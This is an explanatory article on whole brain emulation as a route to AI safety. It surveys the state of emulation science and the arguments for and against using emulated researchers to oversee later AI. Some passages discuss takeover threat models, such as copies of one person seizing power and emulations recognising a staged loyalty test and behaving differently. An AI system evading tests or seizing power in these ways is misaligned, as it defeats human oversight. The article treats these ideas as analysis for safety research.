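# Brain emulations as a research tool for AI safety

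## What a brain emulation is and what has been built so far

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. No human emulation exists, and today's computer models of worms and flies also fall well short of this standard. The usual account of how to build one comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. The plan is to scan a brain's structure in detail, then write software that follows the scan closely enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original.

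Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for AGI. An emulated person (the individual whom a running human emulation would reproduce) would start out with human motives and, as software, would be easy to copy. Emulation might therefore help with AI safety by supplying a lot of trustworthy thinking when it is scarce, which the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes as a way to "scale trusted human cognition during a critical period". In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the fullest recent survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe another hope, that AI whose architecture mirrors the human brain might be easier to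 align with human values. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom separate an emulation from a mere simulation with a small piece of mathematics. Treat the brain as a system that has some state $x(t)$ at each moment. The inputs $I$ and the present state fix the next state, and the state fixes the output:

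$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A program has its own state $X(t)$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the brain if, from roughly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if $F$ also equals $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. The right outputs have to come from these matching inner workings and not from a $G$ chosen to produce them.

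Taken strictly, this standard probably rules out emulating brains at all. Three neurons are enough to produce chaotic behaviour, and two copies of a chaotic system that start in slightly different states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that meets it will do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original would have done on a given occasion.

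A chatbot that imitates a person is far from being a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model picks up the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one. The diary contains too little information to specify the writer's brain, and presumably so does a lifetime of e-mails.

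AI built from scratch, including today's language models, is even further from brain emulation, because engineers design and train it without copying any individual's brain. According to the short guide *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), modern AI architectures are fundamentally different despite similar terminology, such as "neural network". Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI falls in between, since it borrows methods from the brain without copying any particular one. Sandberg and Bostrom expected it as a by-product of emulation research, because partial results would be useful for pattern recognition and for AI generally. Another likely by-product is a partial brain emulation, which would reproduce some of a brain's abilities but not the person.

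Sandberg and Bostrom assume that people can build a brain emulation without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. The builders need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, and reproducing these should be enough to produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that, in practice, the builders need some understanding, if only to know which data to collect and whether the emulation is working.

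### Scan, interpret, run

The 2008 roadmap divides the work into three capabilities. The first is scanning, which requires a dead brain and destroys it. Technicians fix the brain chemically, slice it, and image every slice finely enough to follow the brain's thinnest fibres, which are 50 nanometres across or less.

Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software corrects the distortions, traces each fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and identifies each cell's type. This yields a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To complete the model, interpretation must also determine how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. The last capability is running the model with a simulated body and environment.

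It has proved difficult to get the numbers a model needs from a map of the brain. Electron microscopy, the main scanning method, shows where the synapses are but very little of the molecules that set their strength. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore list recording living brains as a separate capability, alongside mapping and modelling. Researchers use recordings of brain activity to fit the missing numbers and then to check the model. In a zebrafish larva, they can already record from about 80% of the brain. In a human patient, a single high-density probe records perhaps 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that would record them all. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer function almost entirely from structure. There is some evidence that this can work. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that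 the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one region of mouse cortex. Whether every other number a model needs can also be inferred from structure is an open question.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank degrees of success. A scan and a database of parts are milestones but not yet an emulation. The first real emulation would show the general activity of a living brain, such as waking or slow-wave sleep. A better one would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. The next level would be recognisable as a particular individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. Emulations at still higher levels could hold down a human job, or pass as the original person to that person's friends. The list also includes consciousness and personal identity, but Sandberg and Bostrom leave these aside as too poorly understood. Nearly all proposals to use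 emulated people in AI safety assume emulations at the higher levels.

### How much detail a model needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail a brain emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, from psychological modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. At level 4, the model tracks which neurons fire and when, plus the state of the synapses. Level 5 adds the electrical condition of each cell's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9, which means tracking the states and positions of protein complexes. The poll is weak evidence, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still treated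 the question as one for experiments to settle.

Brain emulation can work only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that a model can capture its behavior at some level and ignore everything finer. A laser has this property, since one can predict the beam without following each atom. Turbulent water does not, because small eddies keep feeding into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

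Most large simulations settle for level 4 and a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Its voltage $u$ rises with incoming current $I$ and otherwise drains back towards a resting value:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I.$$

Here $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage decays and $R$ is the membrane's resistance. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and $u$ resets, and the model includes nothing else about the cell. The Hodgkin–Huxley model (1952) adds the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and so reproduces the shape of real nerve impulses. Multi-compartment models also divide each neuron into segments with their own channels, because a neuron's branches do some of the computing. Each refinement takes more computing power and, worse, needs more parameter values that nobody has measured.

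### Firing and learning

A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, but it can leave the synapse that receives it weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds. The synapse can weaken because its limited stock of transmitter takes time to refill. Fairly simple equations fit both the weakening and the strengthening well, and many models include them.

Learning is slower and much less well understood. For someone to remember today's conversation tomorrow, connections between neurons have to change and stay changed, and some may grow or disappear. Here, plasticity means these changes. Under the best-known rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. The basic form of this rule gets the effects of firing rate and bursts wrong.

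Most existing simulations leave out plasticity, mainly because data are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that long-term changes unfold over hours to days and involve chains of molecular reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue. In every species they cover, the longest recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan. A scan captures the connections only as they were at death, so it reveals little about how they would have changed. Modellers also have little incentive to include plasticity. One of the most advanced benchmarks, ZAPBench, scores a model on predicting 30 seconds of activity in a zebrafish larva's brain from the 10 seconds before, and a model without plasticity could in principle do well on it.

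A frozen emulation is one whose connections do not change, so it can react but not learn. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two emulation designs, one simple and one moderately complex, that both omit long-term plasticity. They note that such emulations could not form new memories. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) summarise the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report. Such an emulation must have nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of synapses, a diversity of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing as fine as nerve impulses. The list does not include plasticity, so a frozen emulation could meet this minimum and still fail the roadmap's species-level test, which requires a full capacity to learn. The word "emulation" in an announcement could refer to either standard.

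### Models that exist

The table gives the main models, with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Model | What it covers | Neurons in the model | Where the wiring comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm (2024) | Worm *C. elegans* | 136 | Electron-microscope map, with connection strengths tuned to fit recordings |
| Shiu and colleagues (2024) | Fruit fly brain | about 127,400 | Electron-microscope map of one female fly |
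| Billeh and colleagues (2020) | Piece of mouse visual cortex | about 52,000 detailed, 179,000 simple | Estimates from many separate experiments |
| Blue Brain Project (2024 release) | Piece of rat cortex | 4.2 million | Guesswork from which simulated cells lie close together |
| Yamazaki and colleagues (2021) | Human cerebellum | 68 billion | Connection probabilities from anatomy |
| Lu and colleagues (2023) | Whole human brain | 86 billion | Connection probabilities from brain scans of living people |

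From top to bottom, the neuron counts grow by a factor of several hundred million while the wiring becomes less like that of a real brain, so neuron count is close to useless as a measure of progress.

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. The simulation BAAIWorm models 136 of these neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The body's movements feed back into the nervous system. The virtual worm wriggles in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical attractant, and the correlations among its neurons resemble those in recordings from live worms. It does nothing else, whereas a real worm also learns which smells go with food, sleeps and, if male, searches for mates.

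Researchers have long failed to emulate a worm with only about 300 neurons, which is evidence against the view that a connectome is nearly enough. One reason for the failure seems to be that worms send many signals outside their synapses. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time, measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted. The worm also has over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that spread between cells, and no worm simulation includes them. A neural network can instead learn the worm's dynamics directly from recordings, but predicting far ahead may require much more data. Simeon and colleagues can predict activity about 20 time steps ahead using data from 284 worms, and extrapolate that 180 steps would take roughly 8,400 worms. Still, worms may be a poor guide to mammals,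 since many worm neurons don't fire impulses.

Work on the fruit fly has been more successful. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, and the map that Shiu and colleagues used contains over 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire model and took the connection weights directly from the map. They fitted only one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. They chose its value so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors at 100 impulses a second drove one feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum. The model made 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits that experiments on real flies could check, and 91% were right. This is remarkable for such a crude model, and it is the best evidence so far that wiring alone carries a lot of the information. But the model's neurons are silent without stimulation, unlike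 real ones. The model also leaves out direct electrical links between cells and most chemical modulation, its weights never change, and it has no body. Most of the tests came from just two well-studied circuits. Philip Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 survey that reports these results and holds equity in the startup Eon Systems, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose.

In March 2026 Eon Systems put a fly brain model into a virtual body. A co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, posted a video of it, and a couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, says millions of people saw the posts. The company says the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a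 simulated body*. Futurism reported that the virtual body was an existing one, NeuroMechFly v2, from a Swiss laboratory.

Neuroscientists were less enthusiastic. One objection collected in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* is that the brain model seemed to lack a ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. This cord holds about 33,000 neurons in a male and lies between the brain and the legs. Without it, something else has to turn the brain's output into steps, which makes it hard to tell how much the brain contributes to the walking. Some critics accused the company of gross misrepresentation. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the technical post that followed, is much more modest than the original claims. It describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and credits the earlier models and maps that the work builds on. Its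 details sharpened the critics' objections. Carboncopies sensibly concluded that the field needs agreed definitions and tests before the next such video. Even the threshold for "whole brain" is unsettled. One edition of the 2025 survey sets it at 90% of neurons and the other at 95%. Assuming 140,000 neurons in a fly brain, the Shiu model meets only the lower threshold.

In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Modellers can now use a brain and a nerve cord mapped in the same animal.

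In mammals, only samples of the brain have been mapped. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest densely mapped piece, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, has about 120,000, and by early 2025 people had checked the tracing of only some 1,700 of their long output fibres. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites an estimate that checking a whole mouse brain by hand would cost billions of dollars. The model by Billeh and colleagues takes films as input, and its neurons respond to moving patterns much as a mouse's do, though a later study found a mismatch in another electrical measure, which required adjusting the connections. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex is larger and has more cellular detail, but the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has objected that it is only "realistically connected in the statistical sense". A third approach ignores wiring.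 Wang and colleagues trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicts how the same neurons will respond to new films. Under the roadmap's definitions, this is a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate it gets.

The human-scale models show little more than that a supercomputer can hold that many simplified neurons. Yamazaki's cerebellum model reproduces a reflex eye movement but runs far slower than real time. Lu and colleagues fitted their model of 86 billion neurons to brain scans of people looking at pictures, and its predictions of the viewers' emotional ratings correlated with the real ratings at 0.66. But they drew the individual connections at random from probabilities for blocks of tissue three millimetres across. A person's memories presumably lie in the detail this discards, so the model does not emulate any particular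 person.

Emulating a human brain would require a synapse-level map of it. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from an epilepsy patient, around 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had proofread 104 of them in the original release. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

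## The case for emulated researchers as a safer route to advanced AI

Supporters of building brain emulations before AGI expect that somebody will eventually build AI far more capable than any human. They would rather leave that job to fast emulated researchers than to biological researchers in a hurry.

### Salamon and Shulman's proposal

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman developed the argument between 2009 and 2011 at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, a 2011 conference abstract, Salamon reports that the "vast majority" of workshop participants informally polled at the 2009 Singularity Summit believed emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. The poll is weak evidence because the participants had chosen to attend such a workshop, and another workshop in 2011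 reached a contrary conclusion about whether to speed up emulation. The abstract's three reasons for thinking emulation would make AGI safer deserve more attention than the poll.

One argument for emulated researchers is that people could prepare for them before the technology exists. Psychologists already know a lot about human beings, so the builders could decide whom to copy and design incentive-compatible institutions, whose rules make it in each member's interest to do what the designers want. Writing such rules for an AI built from scratch is much harder, because nobody knows what its goals will be until engineers have built it.

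Emulated people could also supervise later, less human AI. A biological supervisor misses most of what a much faster system does, but emulated supervisors could run fast and share the work among many copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman, Salamon illustrates the point with AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because computers improve and people don't. Emulated people would speed up along with the computers. Suppose hardware performs $C$ operations a second and a researcher's speed-up $s$ grows in proportion to $C$. The amount of computing done in one subjective hour is then proportional to $C/s$, which stays constant, so the AI programs under test never get any faster from the researcher's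 point of view.

The abstract's remaining reason is that fast emulated researchers would encourage engineers to design AGI from a theory of how a mind should function, instead of adding hardware until something capable comes out. Adding hardware is tempting when computing is plentiful and good researchers are scarce, and it tends to produce systems that their makers don't understand. Fast emulations would make theory more attractive by supplying more thought for each unit of computing. This assumes that emulations need fairly little computing power. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a single one would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, and if that is right, the advantage mostly disappears.

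In the talk, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs" because they would have human values. She adds that this has downsides, showing a slide of marching soldiers.

Salamon's most original argument is about testing. An interviewer can surprise a biological candidate with a given situation only once, because the candidate remembers it afterwards. With an emulated candidate, the tester can restore a saved state after each trial and present a different situation to the same person, who remembers nothing of the earlier trial. After enough trials the tester knows how often this person cuts corners or loses patience in a particular job, and can assign copies to the jobs the person does reliably. Salamon compares the result to the Panopticon, the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and calls it "sort of a dystopic vision". She allows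 that moral objections might prevent anyone from doing it.

Even without such a system, she expects emulated people to coordinate more easily, especially when they are copies of one person. They might also take a longer view, since they could live indefinitely and would already have been through one technological upheaval. She offers these as guesses about temperament, but her argument about races is firmer. Competing teams skimp on safety because caution slows them down. If the leading team has fast emulated researchers, they can do far more work than ordinary researchers could before rivals catch up, so the team has time to be careful.

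Other supporters have added reasons that concern society more than the laboratory. AI developers could have an emulated person approve each step of an AI's work for a fraction of what biological staff would cost. A society with emulated criminals would learn to police large computers before dangerous AI arrived. Emulated people would also do some of the work for which companies now want AGI, which would weaken the incentive to build it. But emulation could easily strengthen that incentive instead, because an economy full of emulated workers would probably grow much faster, and a smaller share of a much larger economy could still mean more money for AI.

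Salamon describes emulation as "not a stable state", because emulated researchers who can design AGI will do so sooner than biological ones. People would also start to vary the emulated brains and copy whichever version worked best. A clan of copies of a single person might seize power, and competition might erode human values. She expects history to end in one of four lasting conditions: totalitarianism, extinction, or a rapid self-improvement of AI that people either control or fail to control. She thinks a period with emulations "probably" raises the odds of a good one.

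She is least sure that anyone can make emulation arrive before AGI. Emulation needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and more computational neuroscience, all of which also help people build brain-like AI. So she also mentions the opposite order, in which a partly controlled AGI helps to build emulations, which then build something more sophisticated. Since a human emulation still looks decades away, this may be the version of her proposal most likely to matter.

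### Two dangerous transitions or one

According to Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats brain-inspired AI as the most dangerous of the three routes. Such an AI is as messy as a brain, so engineers would struggle to give it the values they want, and it has no human values of its own. An emulation is at least as messy, but it has compassion and other human values to the extent that the person copied has them. This is Bostrom's main reason for thinking emulation comparatively safe.

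Yet Eth reads Bostrom as ultimately leaning towards AI built from scratch. The human brain limits what an emulation can become, so the more powerful kind of AI will eventually follow. Developing emulations first therefore means going through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

A little algebra shows what this objection requires. Let $p$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations itself ends in catastrophe. Let $q_H$ be the chance that the later arrival of AI does so if biological people manage it, and $q_E$ the chance if emulated people do. Emulation first is safer only if

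$$1-(1-p)(1-q_E) < q_H.$$

With invented numbers, if $p$ is 5% and $q_H$ is 30%, emulated researchers have to bring the risk from AI below about 26%, a modest improvement. If $p$ is 20% and $q_H$ is still 30%, they have to bring it below 12.5%. Bostrom's objection is therefore serious only if emulation is itself quite dangerous or if emulated researchers wouldn't help much, and Eth denies both.

He thinks emulations would be fairly safe because psychologists and psychiatrists could screen them for antisocial tendencies, and because brains tolerate small faults. He also points out that seven billion beings of human intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. This comparison proves less than he wants, since none of them could copy himself overnight or think a thousand times faster than everyone else. His argument that a brain's tangled design would slow down any attempt to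 improve it is stronger. If an emulated person turned out to be dangerous, the rest of humanity would probably have time to react.

Eth expects early emulated people to be better than average at handling the later transition, because people would rather copy somebody more ethical than themselves than somebody less ethical, and public debate would reinforce this preference. He also draws on *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of emulated workers. Hanson expects these workers to be smarter and more patient than most people today, and to make fewer mistakes. But Eth admits that employers in Hanson's economy copy whoever is most profitable, and that firms compete so hard that they may treat safeguards as a luxury. His expectation of unusually ethical emulations therefore applies mainly to the early years, before market competition determines who is copied.

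He also suggests that fast emulated people could serve as teachers. Some engineers hope that AI will learn human values from human feedback, and emulated people could give much more of it in a month than biological people can. Emulations might also make it easier to join an AI directly to a human mind and let the human part supply the wishes, because connecting software to a virtual brain doesn't require surgery.

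Eth recommends speeding up emulation only if this doesn't raise the chance that brain-inspired AI arrives first. He therefore looks for a technology that emulation needs and brain-inspired AI can mostly do without, and chooses nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that would record chemical activity inside the synapses of a living brain. He expects emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive close together and AI built from scratch to arrive at some other time. A small speed-up is more likely to change which of two technologies arrives first when they are close, so better probes should more often put emulation ahead of brain-inspired AI than put brain-inspired AI ahead of AI built from scratch.

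The argument is appealing but depends on two uncertain assumptions. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that scans of dead brains and experiments on tissue are enough, the probes lose their special role. And developing emulations before brain-inspired AI would achieve little if AI built from scratch had already arrived.

### Whom to emulate first

If the first emulated people are going to supervise the arrival of AGI, it matters a great deal who they are. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice of whom to emulate to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They assume that an emulation will become superintelligent, which is far from certain, but choosing carefully makes sense even if it never does.

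Feygin and colleagues look for precedents for choosing whom to emulate in the selection of astronauts, Supreme Court justices and donors to the Human Genome Project. Candidates must be volunteers between 21 and 65 with no brain injury, no conviction for violence and no diagnosis from a list of psychiatric disorders that includes antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. They should be content with their lives, benevolent and not much interested in power. Feygin and colleagues also prefer people who are good at finding new problems to people who are only good at solving them, because software can already do much of the solving.

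To select applicants, the organisers first advertise as widely as possible and weed out anyone obviously unsuitable. They then give the remaining applicants personality tests that are deliberately rather long and tedious, to put off the half-hearted. Finalists live with one another and with the research team for as long as the money lasts. This gives the researchers time to see how the finalists behave in person, and the finalists time to back out.

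For AI safety, Feygin and colleagues want the first person emulated to be experienced in AI research. They would prefer to emulate a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, so that the others could restrain any member who went wrong. They would also like this to happen soon, while limited computing power still constrains what an emulation can do. Some of their criteria conflict. They exclude everyone on the emulation project and their families, to avoid pressure to volunteer, but AI safety is a small field and many of the best candidates might have ties to such a project. They also suggest "passive" people who are averse to conflict. Such people may be pleasant to live with, but they are a poor choice for a supervisor who has to refuse an impatient employer.

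### The uploading moonshot

The argument returned in 2023, when David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, gave a talk on a plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. That November he discussed it with Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The dialogue's organiser says that most plans for AI safety try either to slow AI down or to make safety researchers more productive, whereas this one would run the researchers faster. He compares it to OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to build an automated alignment scientist, and suggests that an emulated human might come with a better guarantee of good motives than a language model.

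The participants argue that using a brain scan has an advantage over training a large neural network to predict a person's brain activity. Such a network learns from examples and may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. A model built from the brain's physical structure simulates the causes of the brain's behaviour, so it relies less on extrapolation. This advantage depends entirely on capturing the right structure, which davidad sees as the main obstacle.

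Davidad reasons that because people react quickly, single neurons must respond faster still, too fast for chemicals to drift much further than the gap at a synapse. Everything else in quick thinking must then be electrical, and voltages in brain tissue exist only across membranes, so a scan has to record the membrane proteins as well as the wiring. He put the chance that this requirement would delay the project at about 70%. His preferred method swells the tissue to eleven times its size in each direction and labels the proteins with fluorescent tags that a microscope can distinguish.

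He worked out the cost during the conversation. A brain and spinal cord of 1,400 cubic centimetres swell to about 1.9 cubic metres. A suitable microscope covers about $10^{-14}$ cubic metres a second, so the job takes

$$\frac{1.9\ \text{m}^3}{10^{-14}\ \text{m}^3/\text{s}} \approx 1.9\times 10^{14}\ \text{microscope-seconds}.$$

Finishing in ten years, or about $3\times 10^{8}$ seconds, would take roughly 600,000 microscopes. At \$200,000 each, they would cost about \$120 billion, before any research or running costs. X-ray imaging at 300 purpose-built synchrotron beamlines would cost about \$3 billion, but X-rays can distinguish very few protein tags. The X-ray method would therefore work only if the shape and size of a synapse reveal which proteins it contains. Researchers would first have to check this with the slower microscope method, on samples from every region of the brain.

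One participant worried more about diagnosing errors than about money. When a simulation disagrees with the living tissue, the fault could lie in the software, the scan, the experiment or some process that nobody has thought of. Davidad proposed practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish, whose activity researchers can record before slicing and scanning them.

The dialogue also leaves open whether the emulation could form new memories, which matters more for safety than the points above. Its organiser recalls davidad saying that the emulation might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery. Such an emulation would be of little use as a researcher, however fast it ran, because research requires building on earlier findings.

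By the time of the dialogue, davidad was no longer pursuing the moonshot himself. He was working at ARIA, a British government research agency, on what he called "a completely different plan". His priorities had changed, but he still defended the feasibility of the older idea in some detail.

### Whether a trusted person's copy stays trustworthy

Salamon, Eth and the moonshot's supporters all rely on the premise that accurate copies of a trustworthy person are trustworthy, even when there are many of them, running at high speed and holding great power. This premise has several weak points.

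The most immediate problem is the accuracy of the copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that small errors in an emulation's plasticity could alter its personality. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Neural firing seems to tolerate errors better, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore talk sensibly on its first day, but its personality could change over the following months. The memo warns of someone "effectively drunk or insane", but a subtler change would be harder to detect. Salamon's method of restarting and retesting would find few such cases unless each trial ran for months of subjective time.

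Even a perfect emulation would keep the flaws of the person it copied. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point to war, prejudice and how easily people are manipulated, and doubt that copying even someone like Gandhi would solve the problem. They prefer to identify useful features of the brain, such as its capacity for cooperation, and reproduce only those. But this gives up the main attraction of emulation, which is that researchers can copy human values without understanding them. The essay *3. Uploading* argues that emulated people would not be aligned with humanity or with each other, because biological people aren't either.

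Supporters can reply that an emulated person should be compared with an unfamiliar AI, not with a morally perfect person. A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* says that when people go wrong, they usually do so in recognisably human ways. The 2026 memo disputes this comparison, arguing that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model, and will have put far more work into training and testing it, than they could with an emulation. The memo is right about the effort, but people have long experience of human character and no comparable experience of any AI system. Whether that experience applies to emulated people depends on how closely their circumstances resemble ordinary life.

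Copying weakens the resemblance. If three independent supervisors each overlook a given danger 10% of the time, all three overlook it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one supervisor have the same blind spots, so all three may overlook it nearly 10% of the time. An offer that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt the others too. A varied team, as Feygin and colleagues recommend, would be safer, but it would lack the easy coordination that Salamon expected from copies.

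Running emulations at high speed could also isolate them. At a thousandfold speed-up, a biological colleague who takes a minute to answer keeps the emulated person waiting almost 17 hours. Such a person might live through decades with only other emulations for company, and nobody knows how that would affect their loyalties. Regular restarts would prevent their loyalties from drifting but also erase whatever they had learned.

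A participant in the online debate *A world of competing human emulations* argues that large differences in power have always invited abuse, and that emulation would allow larger differences than ever before. Another replies that people would think very hard about a plan once emulation looked practical. Perhaps they would, but the plan would have to include ways for others to keep the emulated people in check, because no personality test can show how someone would behave with more power than anyone has ever held. A tester could stage a situation in which the emulated person seems to have such power, but someone who knows that emulations can be restarted will suspect a test.

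Making the emulated person more intelligent would weaken the premise most. Salamon herself warns that once editing starts, "the brains can become inhuman fast". The premise is most plausible for a varied group of unmodified people who run at moderate speed, for limited periods, under outside supervision. They could still do useful research, but with much less of the speed, unity and freedom to experiment that made emulated researchers look valuable.

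## The case that emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Someone could oppose any attempt to create emulated people even if they agreed that such people would make trustworthy researchers. A project to emulate a person must first spend years learning how brains work. Others can use its findings to build AI that has some of a brain's abilities without any of a person's values, and they may well finish before the emulation project does.

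### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this problem technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled when developing one tends strongly to lead to the other, either as a step along the way or as an obvious next step. Anyone who promotes one is then promoting both, and has to ask whether having both is worthwhile.

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours outlines the argument in its summary of Bostrom. Even if building an emulation requires no theory of intelligence, the scans would contain a lot of information about how brains work, and neuroscientists would study them. Some of their findings would help engineers build AI that isn't an emulation. These engineers would need only a few of the brain's methods, whereas an emulation needs nearly all of them plus the details of one person's brain. So work aimed at emulation could easily produce brain-inspired AI first,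 which Bostrom considers the most dangerous kind. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted the same spillover among the benefits of emulation research.

Some people doubt that brain-inspired AI would come before whole brain emulation. They argue that a good model of a neuron wouldn't show researchers how to build an intelligent system, just as knowing how a transistor works doesn't show anyone how to write a chess program. The usual reply is that evolution has already shaped neurons for producing intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. Some of the brain's subsystems are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably copy those well before they can copy the whole. The reply seems right about the order, but copying the simpler subsystems may not produce dangerous AI.

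Coupling makes promoting emulation a gamble, and a little algebra shows when the gamble pays. Suppose that AI built from scratch would otherwise come first, with a chance $W_S$ of turning out well. Let $W_E$ and $W_B$ be the chances of a good outcome if emulation or brain-inspired AI comes first instead. ($W_E$ has to include the risk from whatever AI the emulated people build later.) Extra funding raises the probability that emulation comes first by $a$, and the probability that brain-inspired AI comes first by $b$. The funding improves the overall odds only if

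$$a\,(W_E - W_S) > b\,(W_S - W_B).$$

As an invented example, suppose $W_S$ is 15% and $W_B$ is 10%. If $W_E$ is 35%, the funding does more good than harm as long as $a$ is more than a quarter of $b$. If $W_E$ is only 20%, $a$ has to be larger than $b$. This matches the view of 80,000 Hours, which thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI look very risky and the work makes emulation substantially more likely to precede them. If emulation is so far behind that $a$ is practically zero, the funding's only effect is $b$.

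### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. Participants estimated about a 14% chance of a "win" if AI built from scratch came first, whether or not that AI was designed to be friendly. A "win" meant roughly that superintelligent machines arrive and things go well for humanity. Participants also expected brain-inspired AI to arrive before emulation.

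The other considerations left the group close to undecided, so timing was the tiebreaker. Advancing the technologies behind emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. That would leave less time to prepare and so, other things being equal, lower the chance of a win. The group's best guess was therefore that humanity should not accelerate emulation.

This evidence is weak. The group acknowledged many shortcomings in how it elicited opinions, and it's unclear whether a partly good outcome counted as a win. At least two people who discussed the result soon afterwards thought 14% was far too optimistic. The result also doesn't really contradict the favourable 2009 poll that Salamon reported. Someone can hope that emulation comes first and still think that pushing for it is a mistake, because the push may mostly help something else.

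The tiebreaker also applies to AI built from scratch, because if sooner is worse, nobody should speed that up either. The institute accepted this conclusion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), whose recommendations aim to make a rapid rise to superintelligence controllable, also advise against speeding up AI built from scratch.

Emulation might make up for AGI arriving earlier by giving safety researchers much more subjective time. But people trying to build AGI could run emulations too, so the balance would shift toward safety only if safety researchers controlled most of the emulations. Some people think this could happen, because whoever leads in emulation already has a great advantage and no urgent reason to build AGI. Others see no reason to expect careful people to win the race to emulation if they would probably lose the race to AGI.

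### Why partial success could be worse than failure

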